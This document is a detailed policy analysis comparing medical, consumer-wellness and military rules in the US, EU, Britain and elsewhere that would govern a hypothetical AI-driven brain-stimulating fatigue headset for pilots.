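A company that wanted to sell the pilot's headset to civilians would first have to deal with a regulator, and what it had to prove would depend partly on what it claimed the headset was for. It might first offer the headset as a treatment for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep without warning. Later it might drop the medical claim and sell the same hardware to healthy people who want to stay alert.

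### The headset as a treatment

In the United States, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*, relatively few neurological devices are in class I, the lowest-risk class. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. Class III is for the riskiest devices, including deep brain stimulators. These require premarket approval, so the maker must give the FDA good evidence, normally from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Another route, called De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

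The narcolepsy headset has no obvious equivalent, so its maker would probably need either De Novo classification or premarket approval. If the FDA accepted it through De Novo, a competitor could take the easier route of claiming equivalence to it, and any weakness the agency had tolerated in the headset could become the standard for later fatigue detectors.

The company first has to test the headset on people. If the device poses a serious risk, the trial needs both an investigational device exemption from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. Otherwise, the board's approval is enough. Boards have often classed tDCS studies as lower-risk, which is reasonable when a volunteer receives a weak current at a desk. The same current could be much riskier in a cockpit, because the main danger there is what the pilot might do after receiving it.

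The FDA has published detailed advice only on implanted BCIs. Its May 2021 guidance covers implants that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputations. The FDA invited makers of BCIs worn outside the body to ask for individual feedback. The guidance is not binding, and the agency described it as initial thinking that might change.

Much of the FDA's advice would suit the headset anyway. The FDA recommends that makers describe every part of the system, list all its alerts and safety features, and use flow charts to show what information goes into the algorithm and what its output controls. The risk analysis should show that no single component's failure creates an unacceptable risk. For example, a loose sensor on the headset should not trigger stimulation by producing a signal that resembles drowsiness. Makers should also retest the software after every change and include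 the hazards of algorithm updates in their risk plans. Since a 2023 update, the FDA has generally expected implanted BCIs to meet the more demanding of its two levels of software documentation.

The guidance also covers hazards that arise when a device works as specified but the user misreads it or misses an alert. The FDA wants makers to look for these problems early, but it typically does not require a full usability test before an early feasibility study, a small trial that gathers first safety data while the design can still change. That is sensible for a paralysed patient in a laboratory with engineers present. A pilot, however, would need to know before her first flight with the headset that she could understand its warnings and switch it off while her hands are busy.

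### Changing the algorithm after approval

Medtronic's adaptive implant has a locked algorithm, so patients get the version the FDA approved. The headset's maker might prefer to retrain its fatigue detector as more people wear it, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application.

Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its application the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

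A plan for the headset might let the company retrain the detector twice a year. The company could release a new version only if it flagged at least 90% of sleepy people and no more than 5% of alert people in a test on people whose recordings were not used in training. Raising the maximum current would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

A change plan would close the loophole that Army researchers used for their nerve-agent tests, because the regulator would decide in advance how far an approval extends. Requiring a full application for every update would be stricter, but it could discourage companies from fixing known faults.

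Change plans work less well if the algorithm keeps learning from each wearer during use. A test on other people cannot show how the detector will behave after three months of adapting to one pilot's brain. The plan would have to limit how far the algorithm can drift and require regular checks on each wearer. Keeping the algorithm locked between updates would be simpler.

The FDA has also given advance permission for changes to other parts of a BCI. Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that people with the company's experimental implant can now connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate FDA approval for each device. Approving a category of equipment saves time, but the safety of doing so depends on how tightly the regulator defines the category.

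### Duties after the sale

Since March 2023, makers of new devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to include in their applications a list of the software components and a plan for finding and fixing cybersecurity weaknesses after the sale. These requirements would almost certainly cover a headset that sends recordings to a phone app.

The maker must normally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. If the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public, the limit is five working days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients and individual doctors can choose whether to report. Companies carry out most recalls voluntarily, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably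 likely to cause serious harm.

These reporting duties are only useful if someone connects the harm with the device. If a headset made its wearer more impulsive without her noticing, as deep brain stimulation has done to some patients, she might blame stress for a run of bad decisions and never complain, so the maker would have nothing to report.

### When the maker claims only wellness

The FDA takes a much lighter approach to products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a policy issued in January, the agency does not intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is legally a medical device or whether it meets the rules for one. The maker can therefore expect no enforcement of the duties to:

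- register the product with the FDA
- notify the agency before selling it
- follow the rules on labelling
- run a quality system for design and manufacturing
- report injuries and malfunctions

The FDA counts claims about better concentration, multitasking and decision-making as general wellness, as long as they do not mention a disease. A company could therefore market a general wellness device as one that "helps you stay focused", but not as one that "treats sleepiness caused by narcolepsy".

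However, the product also has to be low risk, and the pilot's headset would not be. The FDA gives a neurostimulator that claims to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low risk, because electrical stimulation can endanger the user. The legal definition of a device also includes products meant to affect any function of the body, whether or not the user is ill. Even if the company deleted every mention of narcolepsy, the headset would still be subject to device law as long as it stimulated the brain.

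The company would have a much better chance if it removed the stimulating electrodes and sold a headset that only measured fatigue and suggested a break. The policy does not mention EEG, but it allows some non-invasive sensors that estimate measures such as heart rate or blood pressure. These products must not diagnose a disease, guide medical treatment, or display unvalidated values that mimic clinical ones. A fatigue score that the company invented has no clinical counterpart, so it is unclear whether the validation requirement would apply.

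The FDA's treatment of inaccuracy is a weak point. In one example, it treats exercise-tracking software as low risk, even though the readings may be wrong, because the maker makes no medical claims. Such errors do little harm to a jogger, but if a fatigue monitor wrongly shows that a pilot or lorry driver is alert, other people could die. The FDA's definition of risk includes danger to "other persons", so the agency could decide to regulate such a monitor, but none of its examples covers one.

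The FDA also warns that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective. An armed force that buys a consumer EEG headset therefore cannot assume that anyone outside the company has tested its accuracy. The policy excludes stimulators, but people still use them at home, some for more than 100 sessions.

### Europe's rule for healthy brains

In the European Union, a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. This definition would not cover a brain stimulator for healthy people, so Annex XVI of the Medical Device Regulation lists products that must follow the rules even though they have no medical purpose. The list includes coloured contact lenses, liposuction equipment, and devices that stimulate the brain with electric currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the skull.

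The Regulation adapts two requirements to people who are not ill. The maker must show that the product performs as claimed, rather than that it has a clinical benefit, so the maker of the headset would have to show that it keeps people alert. The product must also present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. Unlike the maker of a treatment, the maker of a headset for healthy people cannot defend a side effect by pointing to the disease it relieves. These requirements are probably the closest that civilian law comes to a safety standard for the pilot.

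In December 2022 the European Commission moved non-invasive brain stimulators without a medical purpose into class III, the highest risk class. An independent certification organisation, known as a notified body, must examine the design and clinical evidence before the maker can sell such a device. Detailed safety requirements for these products have applied since June 2023, although some already on sale have until the end of 2028 or 2029 to comply fully.

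As a result, a mild stimulator for healthy people can be in a higher class than a similar one for patients. Some brain-stimulation researchers objected that the Commission had exaggerated the risks. The stricter class seems justified for a device that people might wear on every long flight, because little is known about long-term use, but it is harder to defend for occasional use in a laboratory.

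Annex XVI also has gaps. It lists electric currents and magnetic and electromagnetic fields but not ultrasound, and it does not cover devices that only record. An EEG fatigue monitor with no medical claim would therefore fall outside European device law, and it might also avoid enforcement in the United States.

The EU's AI Act adds two relevant bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025 but do not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes. One forbids AI that uses techniques beyond a person's awareness, or deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones, to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The headset's current may work below awareness, but keeping a willing pilot awake would not normally meet the rest of the definition. A headset that made her less able to question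 a dangerous instruction might meet it.

The other ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the preamble, fatigue does not count as an emotion, so systems that detect it in professional pilots, for example, remain legal. A civilian airline could therefore use a headset that detects fatigue, but if a software update let the headset infer anger or anxiety, the airline would need a medical or safety reason to use the new feature.

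AI in a device that needs a notified body's approval also counts as high risk under the Act. The resulting duties, including human oversight and record-keeping, were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

### Who protects the recordings

Device law deals mainly with safety, but a safe headset can still send its wearer's brain recordings to an advertiser. The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996, covers health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them. As Marine Corps Times notes, it does not cover most developers of apps and algorithms, commercial cloud providers or makers of consumer wearables. HIPAA could therefore protect an EEG recording made by a narcolepsy clinic but not the same recording made by the wearer at home.

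The United States has no comprehensive privacy law. According to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026), the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them about neural data. Its rule on reporting breaches of health information probably also applies. But the commission cannot regulate medical devices, and it has to judge unfair or deceptive practices case by case.

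States have moved faster. As of January 2026, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protected neural data by name in their consumer privacy laws. Colorado was the first, in 2024, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Vermont became the fifth in June 2026. Delaware became the sixth when its governor signed a bill on 2 September, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports. Delaware's law takes effect in January 2027 and Vermont's a year later.

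Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), an analysis by a US law firm, explains that Vermont's law applies to any company that handles sensitive data, such as neural data, from at least 3,000 consumers in a year, even if the company has no revenue. The company needs clear and specific consent, which accepting general terms of use does not provide, and it also needs consent to sell the data. It must also write an assessment weighing the benefits of using the data against the risks to consumers.

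Even with consent, the company may use neural data only in ways that are reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for. It could not, for example, use brain recordings from a focus app to generate advertising insights. Cooley thinks there is a credible argument that it could use them to train a better version of the same app, but the law does not settle the question. The answer matters for the headset because retraining the detector would depend on wearers' recordings. The company could use data freely if it removed identifying details well enough to meet the law's standard, but this may be difficult with EEG.

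Enforcement is fairly weak. Only Vermont's attorney general can bring a case, so a wearer cannot sue under the law. Until mid-2029, companies will get 60 days to correct any violation that the attorney general thinks they can fix.

Vermont's definition covers information from measuring the central nervous system, which includes the brain but not the peripheral nerves, so it leaves out recordings from the vagus nerve, for instance. It would probably include a fatigue score calculated from EEG but not one calculated from eye movements, even if both revealed the same thing. Delaware's law deals with part of this problem. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*, it also protects inferences from other data when someone uses them to reveal a sensitive category.

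The neural privacy laws in Colorado, California and Montana do not control what an algorithm does to the brain, as Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, points out in Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*. A company could obtain consent, keep the recordings secure and still stimulate the wearer at the wrong moments.

A separate Vermont bill would have gone further by prohibiting electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent, which is close to Kamieński's worry about closed loops. Legislators removed that rule before passing the bill. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) still recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but it has no penalties. Under the act, an advisory council is to recommend further protections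 by 15 January 2027.

California has also passed a law about employers, Assembly Bill 1883, which is closer to a soldier's situation than a law about consumers. According to CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks state legislation, the bill, which became law on 30 September 2026, bars employers, with some exceptions, from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or recognise emotions. Before the governor signed it, the trade publication HR Dive reported that it set a penalty of $500 per violation, allowed safety monitoring and exempted some defence work. An airline might therefore be able to justify a fatigue headset on safety grounds. A $500 fine is unlikely to deter a large company unless regulators count each worker or recording as a separate violation.

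Chile has gone furthest in principle, amending its constitution in 2021 to protect mental integrity, especially brain activity and information from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023 in a case against Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought a headset and objected to the company storing his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the Chilean health and customs authorities to examine the device.

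The Emotiv judgment shows that a wearer can win in court without proving a physical injury. But the device in that case only recorded, so it is still unclear how judges would treat one that stimulates. Critics cited by UNIDIR argue that terms such as "mental integrity" are too vague for courts to apply, that existing rights might already cover much of the problem, and that early regulation could hold back useful medical devices. The Emotiv case is a partial answer to the vagueness objection, at least for data. Courts would find it much harder to decide whether a headset that made a pilot slightly bolder had violated her mental integrity.

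### International principles

Three international or national texts address neurotechnology more broadly, but none works like device law, which includes approval before sale and penalties for violations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019. Under its nine principles, governments and companies should, among other things, assess safety, protect personal brain data, strengthen oversight bodies, and anticipate unintended use and misuse. Member countries have a political commitment to follow the Recommendation but no legal duty. UNIDIR describes Chile's approach as based partly on it.

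UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The Recommendation advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them. It also calls for explicit consent. Governments should report to UNESCO on what they have done, but the Recommendation is not legally binding.

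China's guidelines, which the science ministry published in February 2024, cover BCI research rather than products on sale. They prioritize restoring lost abilities but allow some enhancement research, including work on devices that regulate attention or memory, if it is strictly regulated and has a clear benefit. That makes them unusually relevant to the headset, although they do not define how much benefit is enough. Ethics committees can apply the guidelines when they review a study, even though the guidelines are not a statute. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation told Marine Corps Times that China may be among the least likely countries to use its own principles.

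### Where civilian oversight is weak

Medical approval can rest on small trials. Medtronic's adaptive implant won approval after a main trial in which only 45 patients tried the new modes at home. The FDA has avoided setting a minimum size for BCI trials, and told companies that wanted a number to talk to the agency "early and often" (McCarty, 2021, *FDA mum on enrollment expectations for studies of brain-computer interface devices*). This flexibility is understandable when a disease is rare and surgery is risky. Neither reason applies to a headset for pilots, since an air force has thousands of potential volunteers who would not need an operation.

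Follow-up is also limited. Medtronic's trial did not follow patients who gave up the adaptive mode. A regulator that relies on trials like this and on voluntary complaints will learn little about people who stopped using a device because they disliked it.

Governments also want approvals to move faster. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), reports that in March China became the first country to approve an implantable BCI for commercial use. The commission says the United States has none on sale, presumably not counting self-adjusting brain stimulators such as Medtronic's. It presents China's speed as a threat to American leadership. Quick approval can help paralysed patients with few other options, but it leaves less time to find harms that are rare or slow to appear.

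Patients can also lose support for an approved implant if its maker goes out of business. Second Sight's customers lost support for their implants, and UNIDIR calls this loss of care "neuroabandonment". Device law generally requires companies to show that an implant is safe when they sell it, but not to set aside money to maintain or remove it ten years later. Regulators could require companies to set aside that money and to leave their technical documents with an independent body.

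## Rules for the armed forces and how they compare

A company that sells the pilot's headset to civilians deals mainly with one regulator, but an air force that wants its pilots to wear it deals with several offices. These offices separately review experiments, medical products, flying equipment and software. Which of them are involved depends largely on whether the air force treats the headset as a research project, a medical product or a piece of equipment.

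### Testing the headset on pilots

US rules protect the pilot best while the headset is still experimental. *Limitation on use of humans as experimental subjects* (10 U.S.C. § 980) bars the Defense Department from spending its funds on research with human experimental subjects unless they give informed consent in advance.

Civilian ethics boards can waive consent for some low-risk studies. Under section 980, boards can't do this for military experiments that test the effect of an intervention on people. The department's research-protection office can grant a waiver, but only if the project advances a medical product that the military needs and may directly benefit the participant. A healthy, rested pilot would gain little from a stimulation trial, so a waiver would be hard to justify. A study that only records her EEG may fall outside section 980, because it doesn't test an intervention.

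The details are in Defense Department Instruction 3216.02, which the Air Force reprints with its own additions in Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024). Several of its provisions deal with rank and career:

- Superiors may not influence subordinates to take part, and may not be present when researchers recruit them or ask for their consent.
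- If researchers recruit a group for a study with more than minimal risk, the ethics board must appoint an ombudsperson from outside the research team. The ombudsperson attends and checks that the recruiters explain that taking part is voluntary.
- The consent form must mention any risk to the volunteer's fitness for duty, security clearance or other privileged access. This could be a pilot's main worry, since an EEG study might pick up an abnormality that grounds her.
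- Reviewers may not count the ordinary dangers of military work when they decide whether a study has minimal risk. Otherwise a researcher could argue that a weak current is trivial compared with flying in combat.

The protections have limits. The lead researcher needs the command's approval, so a commander will know about the study even though he can't attend the recruitment session. Service members injured in a study get the same medical care as for any other injury, but Air Force consent forms for riskier studies must state that the service pays no compensation. Researchers must keep their records for at least three years after a study ends, unless another rule requires longer. That is short, given that James Stanley didn't learn about his LSD doses until 17 years later.

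In Britain, the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee reviews human research that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. Researchers need its favourable opinion before they start. The ministry also has a no-fault compensation scheme for people injured in its trials, an advantage over the American arrangement.

The Air Force also requires researchers doing human research involving AI to explain how they will meet each of the department's ethical principles for AI. Any required scientific review must consider in writing whether they have done so. For a closed-loop headset, researchers would at least have to write down how a person can switch it off.

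### When a test is not research

These protections apply only if the activity counts as research. The instruction covers systematic testing designed to produce generalisable knowledge but excludes operational test and evaluation. US law defines such evaluation as field testing of weapons or equipment under realistic combat conditions to find out whether they are effective and suitable for typical military users.

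Suppose 30 pilots fly simulated night missions with the headset. If scientists are studying whether stimulation reduces fatigue, the missions are research and the pilots can refuse. If a test unit is checking whether the headset is ready to issue, the missions may be an operational test with no ombudsperson, even though the electrodes and current are the same. The Army made a similar distinction in 1953, when it treated Operation TOP HAT as a local field exercise rather than research.

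The instruction also excludes "authorized operational activities", which officials carry out solely to support the defence mission. The Air Force interprets this exclusion narrowly, holding that research meant to contribute to general knowledge is never "solely" for the mission. When an outside institution working with Air Force support decides that its project is an operational test or an authorised operational activity, it must send that decision and the project's plans to a research-protection official. This creates a record of the decision but does not give the pilot a right to refuse.

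One way to narrow the gap would be to treat a test as research whenever it exposes people to a type of stimulation or a strength of current that no ethics board has reviewed. Operational testers could then focus on whether devices that researchers have already studied work in the field.

### Ordering pilots to use an unapproved product

Outside research, the law depends on the type of product. For investigational drugs, *§ 1107* of the U.S. Code allows only the president to waive the requirement for a service member's consent in a particular military operation. The president must determine in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security. Only the defence secretary can request the waiver, and if the president grants it, the secretary must notify the leaders of the congressional defence committees.

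Before the military asks or orders someone to take an unapproved drug, it must tell them in writing that the drug is unapproved, why the military is using it and what side effects it may have. It must also record the drug and the notice in the person's medical file. US forces failed on both points with pyridostigmine in the Gulf War.

Until 2004 the president could also waive consent if obtaining it was not feasible or was contrary to the service member's best interests. Congress removed those two grounds but kept national security, which is probably the broadest of the three, so the change may not have restricted presidents much.

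A 1999 executive order adds checks. The FDA must certify whether the request adequately addresses its standards, the waiver lasts at most a year, and the defence secretary must publish a notice as soon as secrecy rules allow. However, by its own terms, the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

Section 1107 does not cover devices, so it would not entitle the pilot to written notice or an entry in her medical file. But the president could not use it to waive her consent either, and the FDA's ordinary rules require consent from people who test investigational devices, with narrow exceptions. If the air force treated the headset as an investigational device, her right to refuse it might therefore be firmer than her right to refuse an experimental pill.

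Emergency authorisations do cover devices. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360bbb–3*, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The defence secretary determines that there is a military emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack on US forces.
2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product.
3. The FDA authorises a particular product if it is reasonable to believe that it may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is a lower standard than for normal approval.
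4. The FDA normally requires that people learn they can refuse the product.
5. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1107a*, the president alone can waive that option for members of the armed forces, again on grounds of national security.

After such a waiver, the defence secretary may decide that there is no time to inform people of the product's risks in advance. The military then has up to 30 days after use to inform them, or their next of kin if they have died. Late information about a vaccine still helps someone to seek treatment, but a pilot informed a month after her first flight with the headset might already have made dozens of decisions under its influence.

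Fatigue is unlikely to qualify as such an emergency. The law originally dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Congress expanded it in 2017 to other agents that pose an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to US forces. The most recent example, *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (Kennedy, 2026), covers drugs for moderate to severe pain in casualties, including people wounded by firearms and explosives. It does not cover devices or fatigue. It shows that the power now extends to ordinary combat injuries, but a product must still address a serious or life-threatening condition, and fatigue after a long flight probably does not count as one.

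The Department of Defense (2008) has its own instruction on unapproved medical products, including devices. Commanders need approval from the assistant secretary for health affairs to use them under an emergency authorisation, and must prefer FDA-approved products when available. But the instruction applies only to health protection programmes, which it defines as organised preventive or therapeutic treatment. An air force could argue that a headset to enhance healthy pilots is neither, which would leave them with less protection than personnel receiving treatment.

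The instruction is also out of date. Hunnicutt (2026), a lawyer speaking for herself in the Defense Health Agency presentation *The Intersection of FDA Regulations and DoW Operations*, points out that its section on emergency products does not reflect the 2017 law. She also describes regular meetings between senior FDA and defence officials and a list of medical products that the military wants as a priority. An air force that urgently needed a headset could therefore seek faster attention from the FDA while still going through its review.

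### Buying a stimulator as wellness gear

Armed forces already buy nerve stimulators outside the medical route. The US company electroCore sells TAC-STIM, a handheld device that stimulates the vagus nerve through the skin. The way electroCore sells it could serve as a model for the headset, although TAC-STIM is not a closed-loop device and does not act on the brain directly. electroCore (2023) told investors that it sold TAC-STIM through the active-duty military. Sales were small and fell from about $1.2 million in 2024 to $422,000 in 2025, according to the company's annual results.

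Under electroCore's *TAC-STIM Terms and Conditions*, buyers accept that the product is for healthy consumers' general wellness and that the FDA has not cleared it to treat any medical condition. The terms cite the FDA's wellness policy, but the FDA considers stimulators sold to improve memory too risky for that policy. The company's announcement, *TAC-STIM Demonstrates Significant Performance Improvements in Active-Duty United States Air Force Airmen*, makes a broader claim about performance. It is unclear whether the FDA would consider a device with that claim low risk, and a company can rely on the policy without asking the agency.

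The contract also requires buyers to tell electroCore immediately about any death or injury they suspect the product caused, and to report other harmful events within three business days. Buyers need the company's written approval before filing anything about the product with a government authority, although the company may not unreasonably withhold it. Another clause requires buyers to follow the rules on reporting harm, so the approval clause presumably does not block mandatory reports, but it could delay a voluntary warning from a military doctor to the FDA.

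Other terms would be worse for a closed-loop headset than for a handheld stimulator. Buyers must not reverse engineer the product, which would make it hard for an air force to check the algorithm independently. They must also cover the company's losses from injuries that their own acts or omissions helped cause. US law generally stops federal agencies from promising such open-ended payments, and a large military customer could negotiate different terms. But a squadron that buys a few devices with a purchase card may accept the standard ones.

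Consumer headsets have reached elite units too. Moreno and colleagues recount that a US Navy special operations commander called for a non-invasive brain stimulator in 2017. Navy SEALs reportedly tested the Halo Sport, a tDCS headset designed for physical training, at five sites. The reported performance gains, including after lost sleep, did not come from published controlled trials.

Labelling the headset as equipment would not exempt it from device law, so its maker would still have duties under that law. The label matters more for the pilot, because no special consent law covers helmets or oxygen masks, and commanders can order aircrew to wear them. A commander might assume that the same authority extends to a helmet with electrodes.

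The label could also determine who learns about an injury. A Department of the Navy instruction on medical and dental supplies requires reports to the FDA and the manufacturer of all deaths, serious injuries and illnesses caused by medical devices. If a supply officer has listed the headset as flying equipment, a pilot's seizure might lead to an aviation safety investigation without anyone telling the FDA. The algorithm adds another uncertainty, because the 2026 wellness guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

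### Clearing it for the cockpit

Engineers have to clear the headset for the aircraft before a pilot can wear it in flight. Each US service is responsible for the airworthiness of its own aircraft and the safety of what crews wear in them. The engineers would check whether the headset interferes with radios and navigation, whether it keeps working under vibration and at altitude, and whether the helmet still protects the pilot in a crash.

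Weight alone could rule out a helmet-mounted device. According to Moreno and colleagues, a 2009 National Research Council report for the Army held that a new device should add no more than 1 kg to a soldier's helmet and should not interfere with the helmet's stability, its ballistic protection or head movement. A pilot who may have to eject can probably tolerate less added weight, because ejection multiplies the load on the neck.

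A flight surgeon separately decides whether the pilot is fit to fly. The US Army keeps aircrew on the ground for set periods after they drink alcohol or give blood. The Air Force had pilots try go pills on the ground first, so that a bad reaction would not happen in flight. Doctors could also have pilots try the headset on the ground first, and keep them from flying after their first sessions until the after-effects are known.

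In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority regulates flight safety. The government created it after an inquiry into the 2006 explosion of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people. Under its rules, named senior officers known as duty holders are personally answerable for risks to life in the aircraft they oversee. Device law rarely identifies an individual so clearly. If the Royal Air Force adopted the headset, a duty holder would have to accept its risks.

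Consumers have no protection comparable to flight clearance. A lorry driver can buy an EEG headset and wear it on the road the same afternoon. But flight clearance mainly covers physical safety. A headset could do no harm to the radio, the helmet or the pilot's skin and still have an algorithm that stimulates the wrong people.

### Field tests after the Pentagon's cuts

Operational testing is meant to show whether equipment works for ordinary users in realistic conditions, which flight clearance does not establish. Most laboratory trials of brain stimulation have lacked such conditions, and operational testing could supply them. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests for major programmes and reports to Congress. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

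Five months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, arguing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that it had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office's staff would fall from 94 people to 46. According to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

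The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

The cuts might make little direct difference to the headset, because the office might never have overseen it. The office's legal duty covers programmes above high cost thresholds and others that the director or the defence secretary designates. The Air Force's small contracts for brain monitoring and aircrew fatigue are far below those thresholds, so the Air Force would normally be responsible for testing. The director could still designate a small programme for being unusually risky, but an overloaded office is less likely to look for one, and may have nobody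 who understands both AI and brain stimulation.

### Military AI policy

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement suits the headset well, but the principles are general and do not set, for example, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.

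Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. It treats slow testing and certification as obstacles to fielding AI, and provides for a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. It also states that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. The strategy mainly covers software for fighting, intelligence and office work, and there is no public sign that officials have used it to relax the rules on human research.

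Still, it makes the legal status of each safeguard more important. Congress wrote the consent requirement in section 980 and the presidential waiver rules into statute, so the board cannot remove them. The federal regulation on research ethics also has the force of law. But the ombudsperson and the ban on superiors at recruitment sessions come from a departmental instruction, which the department can change without Congress. If Congress wants these two protections to last, it should put them into statute.

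Britain has a more detailed policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from design to disposal and requires teams to assess ethical risks as well as safety. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and each main part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI. A British team working on a headset would therefore have to consider its effect on the wearer and name the people who accept the risk. JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff as policy, but it does not give an injured pilot a separate right to sue.

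### Where civilian law stops

Several civilian laws exclude military activity or make exceptions for it, and their wording differs in ways that matter.

- The EU's AI Act, in Article 2(3), excludes AI on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" is important. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply.
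- The EU's aviation safety regulation of 2018, in Article 2(3)(a), excludes aircraft and their equipment "while carrying out military" activities, among others.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in Article 2(2)(a), does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law", which usually include national defence. Member states can set their own rules.
- Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, in section 26, allows exemptions from many of its provisions where "defence purposes" require them. The ministry has to justify each exemption.
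- The US health-privacy rule under HIPAA, at 45 CFR 164.512(k)(1), lets health care providers share service members' information for activities "deemed necessary by appropriate military command authorities" to carry out the mission.

The HIPAA exception would probably affect the pilot most. A military doctor may be able to tell her commander that her EEG looks abnormal if the information bears on her fitness to fly, whereas a civilian doctor normally cannot tell a patient's employer about such a result. State laws on neural data would help little, since they generally exempt government bodies and most do not protect people acting as employees.

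These exclusions mostly free the armed force rather than the company. US device law has no general exemption for sales to the military, so the maker of a brain stimulator must still report serious injuries and, unless an exception applies, get FDA authorisation. According to the Air Force's research rules, the FDA regulates a study abroad if it would regulate the same study in the United States. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general military exclusion either, so a company that sold the headset in Europe would still have to meet the strict rules for non-medical brain stimulators. If it sold the same model to airlines, it would also have to comply with the AI Act.

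### The three regimes side by side

The table compares the main US rules for a headset that stimulates healthy or sick people. The consumer column assumes the company relies on the FDA's wellness policy, whether or not the FDA would agree that the policy applies.

| Question | Medical | Consumer wellness | Military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | FDA; an ethics board for trials | Nobody before sale | Ethics board and command for research; airworthiness staff and flight surgeon for flight; buying unit for equipment |
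| What evidence? | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device on sale | None before sale, though claims must not mislead | Scientific review for research; physical safety for flight; no fixed standard of benefit for equipment |
| Consent and refusal | Patient can refuse or stop | Buyer decides | Strong right to refuse research; president can waive refusal of emergency products; no specific right to refuse equipment |
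| Algorithm changes | New application for significant changes, or a change plan with FDA authorisation | No approval | New review if they alter research risks or flight safety; no specific rule for adaptive brain devices |
| Monitoring after release | Maker handles complaints and recalls; FDA can demand studies of some devices | No enforced duty | No dedicated programme for neurotechnology |
| Incident reports | Maker reports deaths and serious injuries to FDA | FDA does not enforce reporting | FDA and maker for medical devices; aviation safety channels for flying equipment |
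| Data | HIPAA covers clinics and insurers | Federal consumer law; neural data laws in some states | Commanders can obtain some health information; no special rule for neural data |
| Public disclosure | FDA publishes approvals and many incident reports | Mostly up to the company | Public notice of consent waivers for drugs; other information may be secret |
| Redress | Malpractice and product claims, though FDA approval blocks many claims over class III devices | Consumer and product claims, often through arbitration | Medical care and disability benefits; the Feres doctrine bars most suits against the government |

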